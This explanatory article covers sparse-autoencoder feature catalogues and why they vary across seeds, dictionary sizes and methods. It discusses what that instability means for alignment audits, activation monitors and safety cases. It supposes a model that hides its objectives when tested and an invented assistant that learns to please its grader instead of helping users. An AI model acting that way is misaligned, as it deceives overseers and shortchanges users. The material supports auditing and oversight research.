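# Treating feature catalogues as provisional in alignment audits and safety arguments

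## What a feature catalogue is and what safety work uses it for

A feature catalogue is a list of the units into which researchers have divided a neural network's internal activity, with a short description of each. Such lists come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs. Engineers choose a model's architecture and training procedure, but not what the numbers inside it come to represent, so researchers use catalogues to try to describe this after training. Some catalogues have tens of thousands of entries, and the largest have millions.

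Safety researchers search feature catalogues for signs that a model has aims its developers never intended. They also use single entries as alarms, and cite entries as evidence that a model is safe enough to use. But a catalogue depends on the tool that produced it as well as on the model. Researchers who retrain the tool, resize it or swap it for another often get a different list, even though the model has not changed.

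### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called its *activation*. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so many of the field's terms are geometric. A *direction* in this space gives a weight to each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results (0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, say) measures how far the activation points in that direction. A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of a group of directions, such as a plane.

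A *neuron* is one built-in unit of a layer, defined by the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It is the simplest kind of direction because it involves only one of the layer's numbers. Researchers usually mean the units inside a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's information separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that neurons are special axes of the computation there because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one individually. In the residual stream, the running total to which the layers add their results, no operation singles out one axis over another, and a meaningful quantity can lie along any direction.

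Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects the concept's expression. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace a feature and treat its meaning as something that still has to be shown. The cautious course is to define a *feature* as a unit, usually a direction, that a method proposes as carrying one meaning. A *feature catalogue* is the full set of features and labels that one run of one method produces for one model.

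### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *decomposition method* is any procedure that splits a model's activations or computations into features. The standard one is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that reconstructs the model's activations from a few active features at a time. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the activations at one place in the model, and train the SAE on them.

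The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for each of m features:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions v₁ to vₘ, plus a constant c:

ĥ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ + c

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions so as to make the following loss small, on average over all the collected activations:

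loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the reconstructed one. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes the total strength of all features, and λ sets how strongly.

For example, suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reconstruct the activation exactly in two ways. It could use strength 1.2 on (1, 0) and 1.6 on (0, 1), with a sparsity penalty of 2.8λ, or strength 2 on (0.6, 0.8) alone, with a penalty of 2λ. The description with one active feature therefore has the lower loss.

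The penalty is meant to keep the number of active features small. Training can't minimize that number directly, because small adjustments to the SAE almost never change it, so the penalty uses the features' total strength instead. The SAE could lower this total without activating fewer features by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, so researchers fix the length of every direction at one. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, with k often between 32 and 150, according to Barez and colleagues.

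The researcher chooses m, either λ or k, the point in the model to examine, and the text to run through it. One public catalogue on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such lists, has 24,576 features for a single point inside GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The activations there have 768 numbers, so the catalogue has 32 directions for every dimension, a ratio that nothing in GPT-2 small dictates. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 percent of the features in a poorly tuned SAE can be dead, meaning that they never or almost never activate, so not every entry is usable.

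An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model but not the computation that produced them. A *transcoder* has nearly the same equations, but it is a sparse model that predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer does. A *circuit* is a set of connected components, which may be neurons, features or whole blocks of the model, said to produce one behaviour.

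### How an entry gets its label

Training an SAE yields numbered directions without names. A person, or more often a language model, then writes a *feature label* for each one, the short description in the catalogue. Usually, researchers show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask what they have in common. They can score the resulting label by checking how well it predicts where the feature will activate in new text.

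According to Joshi and colleagues, a good score for an automatically written label is evidence that the description distinguishes text on which the feature is active from text on which it is not. It does not establish that the feature corresponds to the concept in the description, which is what researchers hope to conclude. They add that such labels can score highly even on random structure. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network may not use a feature even if words describe it well.

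To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers need an *intervention*, which means changing an internal quantity and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues list three checks. Switching the feature off should remove the concept from the model's responses, switching on that feature alone should produce the behaviour, and the effect should match the label without bringing in other concepts. An entry that has passed all three is much better evidence than one with only a plausible label, but the two can look alike in a catalogue.

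### From neurons to learned features, and partly back

Early researchers read neurons one at a time and found that many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, judged the neuron not to be "a natural unit for human understanding" and proposed SAE features instead. Transcoders followed in 2024. Some researchers have since returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through neurons directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) matched many transcoder features to single neurons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability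 company Goodfire made the broadest case in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its original evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer three of the old objections to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. The question is still open, and a pseudonymous critic, inneratom-ai (2026), objects in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons per token, even if they need a smaller share of their neurons.

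The dispute matters in practice for safety work because neurons are part of the model, so retraining an interpretability tool cannot remove them. If neurons turn out to be good units, a catalogue of them could be more than provisional, though their labels would still be open to revision.

### Three uses in safety work

An *alignment audit* is an investigation into whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviours. Auditors can learn a lot from a model's answers, but a model with a hidden objective may give harmless answers whenever someone is testing it. Barez and colleagues therefore include intents that do not show in outputs among the cases where internal evidence is most needed. An auditor with a catalogue runs the model on revealing prompts, notes which features are active, searches the labels for suspicious words and reads the example passages for the promising entries. Even an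 incomplete catalogue can lead the auditor to useful evidence. To test whether such searches succeed, researchers use *model organisms*, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and found that this helped an auditor uncover the planted behaviour.

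A *monitor* is a detector that runs while a model works and raises an alarm. The simplest version built on a catalogue watches one feature and raises the alarm when its strength passes a threshold. The main alternative is the *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, for instance from honest and dishonest answers. Using an SAE feature avoids the need for labelled examples, but somebody must first train the SAE and find the right entry in the catalogue. The monitor can work even if that entry is badly labelled, because it is judged by how often it catches the problem and how often it raises a false alarm. Interest in both approaches has grown because developers worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable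 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from its older goal of decomposing models completely, and monitoring activations is now one of its priorities.

The third use of a catalogue, as evidence in a safety case, is the most demanding. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, in which the overall claim is broken into smaller ones, each backed by evidence. Feature evidence is attractive where testing is not enough. As Barez and colleagues note, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, and some guarantees have to hold for inputs that nobody has tried. A developer might therefore want to claim that no feature related to deception was active in a large sample of conversations. How well this claim supports the safety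 case depends on how completely the catalogue covers the model's features. Overlooking a feature loses an auditor a lead, but it can make the conclusion of a safety case false. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features of the model.

### Feature 4217

In an invented example, a company trains an assistant by reinforcement learning. A grader (a person or a program) scores the assistant's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Before release, an auditor trains an SAE on activations from a middle layer, has a language model write the labels, and reports that "feature 4217, pleasing the grader" is active when the model answers users. If the label is right, training may have produced a model that aims for high scores, and such a model could give users answers that look good instead of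 answers that help them.

Some weeks later a colleague goes over the work and finds no such entry. That could come about in four ways.

The label's wording may have changed. The colleague reads the same passages and calls the feature "deferential tone", but the direction and every measurement of it are unchanged.

The unit may have changed because the colleague retrained the SAE from a different *seed* (the random starting point of a training run) or made it larger. Entry 4217 may now be about something else, with no other entry closely matching the old direction. This would not be unusual, since Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur from one seed to another.

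The colleague may have used a different method, such as training a transcoder or listing neurons, whose units describe a different part of the computation or divide it differently.

Alternatively, the assistant may really have lost its tendency to please graders, since the company has trained it further in the meantime.

Only the last of these changes the assistant. Rewording a label, retraining an SAE or switching methods leaves the model's weights unchanged, so users still get the same answers. If the assistant was tailoring its answers to a grader before the colleague's check, it still does so afterwards.

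If the next catalogue has no such entry, the auditor's measurement still holds, and anyone with the old SAE can confirm that the activations on those conversations pointed in a certain direction. The interpretation is now in doubt. The new SAE may have missed something real, or spread it over several entries with less striking labels. Or the old SAE may have found a direction that plays no role in the model's computation, and a language model then gave it an alarming label. Comparing the two catalogues will not show which of these happened. *Cross-method agreement*, where methods that could have failed in different ways reach the same finding, would be better evidence. How much we can infer from a disagreement between catalogues depends on whether a network has a single correct list of features.

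## Theory: why one network can support several catalogues

Two feature catalogues can fit a network's activations equally well and have no entries in common. A two-dimensional example shows how.

### Two dictionaries for one circle

Suppose that the first two numbers of a model's activation always give a point on a circle of radius 1, that these points lie evenly round the circle, and that the remaining numbers carry unrelated information. A *dictionary* is the set of directions in an SAE's decoder. Dictionary A has three directions in the plane of the circle, 120 degrees apart:

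a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Dictionary B is A turned by 60 degrees:

b₁ = (0.5, 0.87), b₂ = (−1, 0), b₃ = (0.5, −0.87)

Every point on the circle lies on one of A's directions or between two neighbouring ones, so a weighted sum of at most two directions rebuilds it exactly. The same goes for B. For a point θ degrees past a₁ on the way to a₂, the strengths are sin(120° − θ)/sin 120° for a₁ and sin θ/sin 120° for a₂. The point (0, 1), at 90 degrees, therefore has these two descriptions:

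(0, 1) = 0.58 a₁ + 1.15 a₂

(0, 1) = 1.15 b₁ + 0.58 b₂

The reconstruction error is zero in both, and the total strength, which the sparsity penalty depends on, is 1.73 in both. Other points can need less total strength in one dictionary than in the other. For example, the point (1, 0) needs 1 in A and 2 in B. But averaged over the whole circle, the total is about 1.65 for each. A real encoder is too simple to compute these ideal strengths exactly, but its errors would be equally large for both dictionaries because rotating the circle leaves it unchanged. The SAE's average loss is therefore the same for A, B and any other rotation of A, so the seed would determine which one a training run found.

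Researchers usually compare catalogues by measuring the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A common rule counts two features as the same if the cosine is at least 0.7. The nearest directions across A and B are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so by this rule the dictionaries share no features. Each direction in B is the exact opposite of one in A, but the two are still different features. Because strengths can't be negative, they are strongest at opposite points of the circle and would get different labels.

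Yet the plane is the same for both dictionaries. If an auditor removes it by subtracting the part of the activation that lies in the plane, the first two numbers become zero whichever dictionary the auditor started from. But the effect of removing a single feature depends on the dictionary. At the point (0, 1), switching off the strongest feature in A leaves 0.58 a₁, which is (0.58, 0), while doing the same in B leaves 0.58 b₂, which is (−0.58, 0). If a later layer responds to the sign of the first number, these two interventions push the model in opposite directions.

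### Concepts with more than one dimension

Circles like this one occur in real language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found the days of the week arranged in a ring and colours on a bowl-shaped surface with the hues running round it. They call these curved lines and surfaces of few dimensions *manifolds*. The model also uses them. When the team gradually moved an activation from the typical position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", the probabilities of its possible answers changed smoothly.

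An SAE represents a shape like this well when a small, fixed group of features spans the subspace containing the shape and the same group is active at every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*. Alternatively, each feature may cover its own part of the shape, or many overlapping features may represent it together so that no small group accounts for it, which they call *dilution*. To see when each case arises, they built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and trained SAEs with different limits on the number of active features. Capture was best at about four active features. With fewer, the SAE split shapes across unrelated groups, and with many more it used redundant features.

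The team trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and kept those that reconstructed the activations well. The result was dilution, with each shape taking many more features to reconstruct than its subspace has dimensions. Along the line of years, some features were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others marked the decade. On the ring of weekdays, the boundaries between features fell in different places for different SAE designs.

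Bhalla and colleagues use this to explain why catalogues are unstable. Several sets of directions can cover the same shape, so different seeds may give "different but equally valid decompositions". The circle above is the simplest case. It is less clear how much of the instability this explains. They describe such shapes as ubiquitous, but they picked their examples, such as temperature and age, because these concepts vary smoothly. If a yes-or-no concept has its own direction, no rotation of that direction would work equally well for an SAE.

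If the meaning belongs to a group of features, an auditor has to find that group. Looking for features that point in similar directions is a poor way to do this, because features that cover different parts of one shape can point in quite different directions, as a₁, a₂ and a₃ do. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on three known concepts. Two measures of which features tend to be active together worked best, and similarity of direction failed to pick out the right groups. One of the two is the Ising model from physics, which separates direct links between features from coincidences that occur because some features are active nearly everywhere. It recovered the features for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

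One concept can also appear several times in the same catalogue. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe how a model could keep track of word order by adding a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to the current one. A direction for "toxic" would then have an "echo", a second direction meaning that the previous token was toxic. An SAE would list both, so two auditors who each found a correct "toxic" feature could be looking at different directions. A detector might work well with just one, but an intervention to make the text less toxic might need a particular mixture of the two. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as plausible, but not established, for real networks.

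### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks have this property, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour meets a given standard.

To find out, the team used networks small enough for a computer to go through the candidates exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They followed two strategies that interpretability researchers use. One strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs by itself and then interpret its neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on). The other is to start with an algorithm, here a way of building XOR out of simpler gates,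 and look for neurons that play the part of its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed those neurons and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Uniqueness could fail at two points in each strategy, and it failed at all four:

- The network contained 85 different circuits that reproduced its outputs perfectly.
- Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.
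- The team tried two algorithms, and both passed the intervention test perfectly.
- Between them, the two algorithms matched the network in 159 different ways, so even a fixed algorithm had no single location.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Preferring simpler explanations still left more than one.

These are toy networks, and larger models may allow fewer alternative explanations. When the team trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, and a language model has far more to compute than that. However, the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Experiments are needed to find out how much circuit-finding methods disagree on language models.

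Méloux and colleagues found multiple explanations even though they trained no SAE and used the network's own neurons as their units. So even if neurons turn out to be the natural units for a catalogue, researchers could still disagree about what those neurons compute together.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations for one network may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. That seems right for a monitor, but less satisfactory for an auditor who wants to know whether a model works out what its grader wants before it answers. If two explanations pass every test and only one includes that step, the auditor still can't tell whether the model takes it.

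Joshi and colleagues use identifiability more constructively, to ask what can be recovered from the evidence whichever acceptable explanation is chosen. Hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart form an *equivalence class*, and a researcher may assert whatever all the hypotheses in the class share. In the circle example, the class contains every rotation of dictionary A. These rotations all share the same plane, so the plane is identifiable, but none of the individual directions is.

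New kinds of evidence can shrink the class. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet, because only one is magnetised. Intervening on a network can likewise reveal differences. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes input only from the first of the circle's two numbers. The activations don't distinguish the direction (1, 0) from any other, but changing the activation along it affects that neuron, while changing it at right angles does not. Defenders of natural units can fairly say that the circle shows only that activations may fail to determine the units, and that the model's weights might still determine them.

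### What survives a change of theory

Philosophers of science have long faced a similar difficulty with theories. Many successful theories relied on entities that later scientists rejected, so it is risky to believe in the entities of today's theories. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if successful theories predicted so much while being entirely wrong. In 1989 John Worrall proposed a way to respect both points, now called structural realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) sets out his main example. Augustin Fresnel explained light as a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced the ether with an electromagnetic field but kept much of the mathematical form of Fresnel's theory. Worrall concluded that we should believe what a successful theory implies about structure and suspend judgment about what its entities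 are like.

The entry gives another example from chemistry. Chemists once thought that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and Lavoisier replaced this with the theory that burning takes up oxygen. Phlogiston doesn't exist, but both theories classify burning, breathing and the conversion of metals into powdery oxides as one kind of process, and smelting ore as its reverse.

Philosophers distinguish two versions of structural realism. The *epistemic* version holds that we can know how unobservable things are related, but not their nature. The *ontic* version holds that structure is more fundamental than objects. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) uses similar categories to sort the ways researchers talk about neural networks. Researchers who speak of discovering the factors that generated the data sound like realists about structure. Those who call representations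 artefacts of the architecture and loss function treat structure as something people impose.

The epistemic version is enough for thinking about catalogues. It suggests that researchers should treat single entries as provisional and look for relations that stay the same when the catalogue changes. But Maxwell started from different assumptions and explained more than Fresnel had, whereas an SAE retrained from a new seed shares all the assumptions of the old one and isn't a better theory. Structure that survives a new seed may therefore reflect the method, so structure that survives a change of method is better evidence about the network.

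Three kinds of structure are plausible candidates.

The directions in dictionaries A and B differ but span the same plane. Saying that two catalogues share a subspace is informative only for small groups of features, because catalogues with many more directions than dimensions normally span the whole space. Measurements are needed to establish whether retrained SAEs recover the same small subspaces.

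The cosine between any two directions is −0.5 within A and also within B. A table of these similarities would therefore be identical for the two dictionaries, even though none of their features match.

Removing the plane has the same effect on the model's behaviour whichever dictionary led the auditor to it. The same is true of rotating every activation around the circle by a given number of degrees.

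Similarities alone can produce false matches. Suppose the model has a second circle, for colours, in another plane. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in that plane would give the same table of similarities, although they are unrelated to the first circle. False matches are even easier in large catalogues, because most pairs of features are close to perpendicular, so one small group of nearly perpendicular directions has much the same table as another.

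### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman found the general form of this weakness. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this claim, taken strictly, would leave us knowing almost nothing.

Under Newman's definition, two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that whenever a relation holds between members of one system, a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. For example, a drawing with a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other has the same structure as the group. If there are four people and each knows exactly two of the others, the lines form a ring.

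For any four coins, some relation between them has the structure of a ring. We can lay the coins out in any order and call two of them related if they are neighbours, counting the last and the first as neighbours too. So if we learn that some relation among the coins forms a ring, we learn only that there are enough coins. Newman argued that, in the same way, if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing about the world except how many things are in it. A statement about structure is informative only if it concerns a relation we have already specified, such as acquaintance.

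Philosophers still disagree about how serious this problem is. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that the charge of triviality does not show that structural claims are uninformative. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, thinks the simplest answer is to return to one of the usual reasons for structural realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi's proposal to count only natural or causally significant relations, and William Demopoulos's reply that a theory can make significant claims about unnatural relations too. For catalogues, the causal option looks the most promising because researchers can intervene on a network directly.

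### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that intervening is not enough by itself. They studied *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. For example, the sentence "Anna and Tom found a coin, and Tom gave it to" should continue with "Anna". One algorithm for such sentences records the order of the names, then uses that record to choose the answer. To test whether a network does this, researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activation so that one part of it stands for the record. They replace that part with the corresponding part from a run on a different sentence, then reverse the map. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change exactly when the algorithm's would.

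Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in this setting amount to rotations and reflections of the activation space. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if any reversible function is allowed. Their theorem needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. No layer may lose information about the input. Every output must be reachable from some activation at every layer. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. When these assumptions hold, every algorithm that solves the task passes the test perfectly on the network.

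An unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself. Each activation corresponds to exactly one input, so the map can act as a lookup table from activations to inputs, and hence to the algorithm's answers. Because some activation produces each possible answer, the map can also supply one that produces the required answer. We therefore learn very little about the network from the existence of such a map.

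The team then trained such maps on models from Pythia, a family of small open language models. With a flexible map, the name-order algorithm perfectly matched the untrained version of every model. A network with random weights has not learned to track names, so the apparent algorithm can only have come from the map.

Sutter and colleagues don't discuss Newman, but their argument closely parallels his. A philosopher who may choose any relation can find every structure in any large enough collection of things, just as a researcher who may choose any map can find every algorithm for a task in any network that meets the theorem's conditions. The newer result also suggests that causal evidence may not be enough to answer Newman. The interventions in these experiments were real changes to a network with measured effects, but they revealed little because the researchers had put no limits on the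 map.

### Fixing the map and testing new cases

Newman's own remedy also applies here. If a researcher decides which kinds of map to allow before seeing whether they work, the claim can turn out to be false. Linear maps did fail in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, and they failed where one would expect. For the largest Pythia model they tested, the match under a linear map improved roughly in step with the model's skill at the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

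This evidence for linear maps is encouraging but doesn't fully justify them. Sutter and colleagues admit that they are drawn to the linear view but can't make the argument for it precise. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may itself supply part of the solution. A curved concept such as a circle needs a plane rather than a single direction, but removing a plane is still a linear operation. An auditor can therefore rule out flexible maps and still allow for concepts with several dimensions.

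The other safeguard is to test the claim on new cases. In another experiment, the team trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with none of the same names. Its accuracy was low, as expected if it had worked as a lookup table. Ordinary held-out sentences had not exposed the problem because they used names from the training sentences. The new cases have to differ from the old ones in whatever respect the map could have memorised.

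Neither safeguard guarantees a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms directly to groups of neurons, without a flexible map between them, and still found 159 perfect matches. However, their XOR network has only four basic inputs, which left few new cases for testing the matches. A language model can be tested on endless new inputs, and each one may rule out some of the rival explanations.

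In the invented audit of the assistant and its grader, the auditor could restate the finding without mentioning feature 4217. The new claim might be that a subspace of at most three dimensions, found from one set of conversations, affects how far the assistant tailors its answers to the grader. The auditor would fix the number of dimensions and how to score tailoring before looking at the results. Removing the subspace should reduce tailoring in conversations on other subjects and with other graders, while removing a random subspace of the same size should not. If the claim passes these tests, a new catalogue with no entry for pleasing the grader doesn't refute it. If the effect disappears with unfamiliar graders, the auditor may have mistaken a property of the original conversations for an aim of the model.

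## Experiments that run the same method again

Theory shows that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, but not how much the features differ in practice. The simplest way to find out is to change the seed and keep the model, text and settings the same.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, began with two SAEs of 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M. An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method. It gave each feature exactly one partner in the other SAE and made the average cosine similarity between partners as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared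 if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Only 42 percent of the features passed. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent passed. Training more SAEs recovered the missing features only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of each one's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

A cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, matches this close are extremely unlikely to occur by chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this by rotating one of two dictionaries at random, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any real correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no feature had a match at 0.7.

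Some of the unmatched features looked sound. One was labelled as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to a few characters inside longer words. An auditor who found the first feature would have had no reason to doubt it, even though it was missing from the second catalogue.

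Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They trained TopK SAEs (which keep only the k strongest features) on Pythia 160M and got an average cosine of 0.80 between paired features. This is compatible with the lower figures, because close but imperfect matches raise an average, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted only features that passed both tests. Song's team also used half as many features and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results.

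They adapt a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose that every activation is an exact combination of at most k features, that the data include enough different combinations, and that no two combinations of k features give the same activation. Then any two dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scaling of their features. The circle in the previous section breaks the last condition, because any two of dictionary A's three directions can produce every point in the plane if strengths may be negative. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem gives a reason to expect agreement but doesn't guarantee it.

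All three teams fed the text to every SAE in the same order. An auditor at another organisation would probably use different text as well as a different seed. Lim and colleagues think a shared order makes dictionaries easier to match, so catalogues from fully independent teams may agree even less.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features could be *canonical*, meaning unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on one layer of GPT-2 small.

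"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" introduced *stitching* to test completeness. The method adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the combined SAE adds it twice. Features whose best match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error.

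Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with the SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. Where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller SAE was missing something, and each further step up in size, as far as 12,288 features, added more features of this kind.

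Larger dictionaries can fail in a different way, by combining separate concepts into one feature. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features and activate two of them for a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. Sparsity favours the larger SAE, even though each of its features combines a colour with a shape.

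Leask and colleagues looked for compound features by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It rebuilt each of 49,152 directions from about four of its 2,304 features. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the labels of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

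The evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence against completeness. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variation among the directions, so "Einstein" is not simply the sum of its parts. But both results matter to someone searching a catalogue, because a small one may have no entry for pleasing the grader, while a large one may have only narrow compounds, such as pleasing the grader in coding tasks.

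### The reappearance probability

A comparison of two SAEs gives each feature a yes or a no. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, wanted a graded measure, so they trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated, for each of its features i, the probability that another training run would find it again:

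p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

Here Xᵢ is the number of the other 95 SAEs that contain a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of feature i. The team called a feature *stable* if p̂ᵢ was at least 0.95 and *unstable* if it was at most 0.05. An unstable feature therefore had a match in at most four of the other SAEs.

The probabilities formed two clusters, with about half the features stable, 8 to 10 percent unstable, and the rest spread between. On average, a feature had a probability of about 0.75 of turning up again. This looks much better than 30 percent, but the SAEs were smaller and the rule compared only decoder directions.

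Stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the labels for unstable features and 32 percent of those for stable ones. Typical unstable features responded to words beginning with "Tor" or "wr". The stable features included one for "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, and another for reflexive pronouns.

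To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, the team switched off random samples of each. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the unstable features' lower activity. They then measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when they replaced its real activations with these reconstructions. Removing unstable features changed both measures only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage.

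This is somewhat encouraging for defenders of natural units, because the features that contribute most are also the ones that recur. The share of unstable features varied widely, however. It was only 0.5 percent in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 features reduced the share from 22 to 9 percent in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6 to 47 percent in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Longer training helped up to a point, but in the main GPT-2 setting about 8 percent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

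### Subspaces that recur

Unstable features may fail to recur because they are noise, or because each SAE divides the same region of activation space differently. To compare these explanations, Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions along which one SAE's unstable features were spread. The subspace of those directions captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as that SAE's own main directions did. So the region recurred even though its individual features did not, much as in the circle example.

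The team also built artificial data to check that this mechanism could produce unstable features. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself far better than chance. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable. The team acknowledges that it doesn't prove every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

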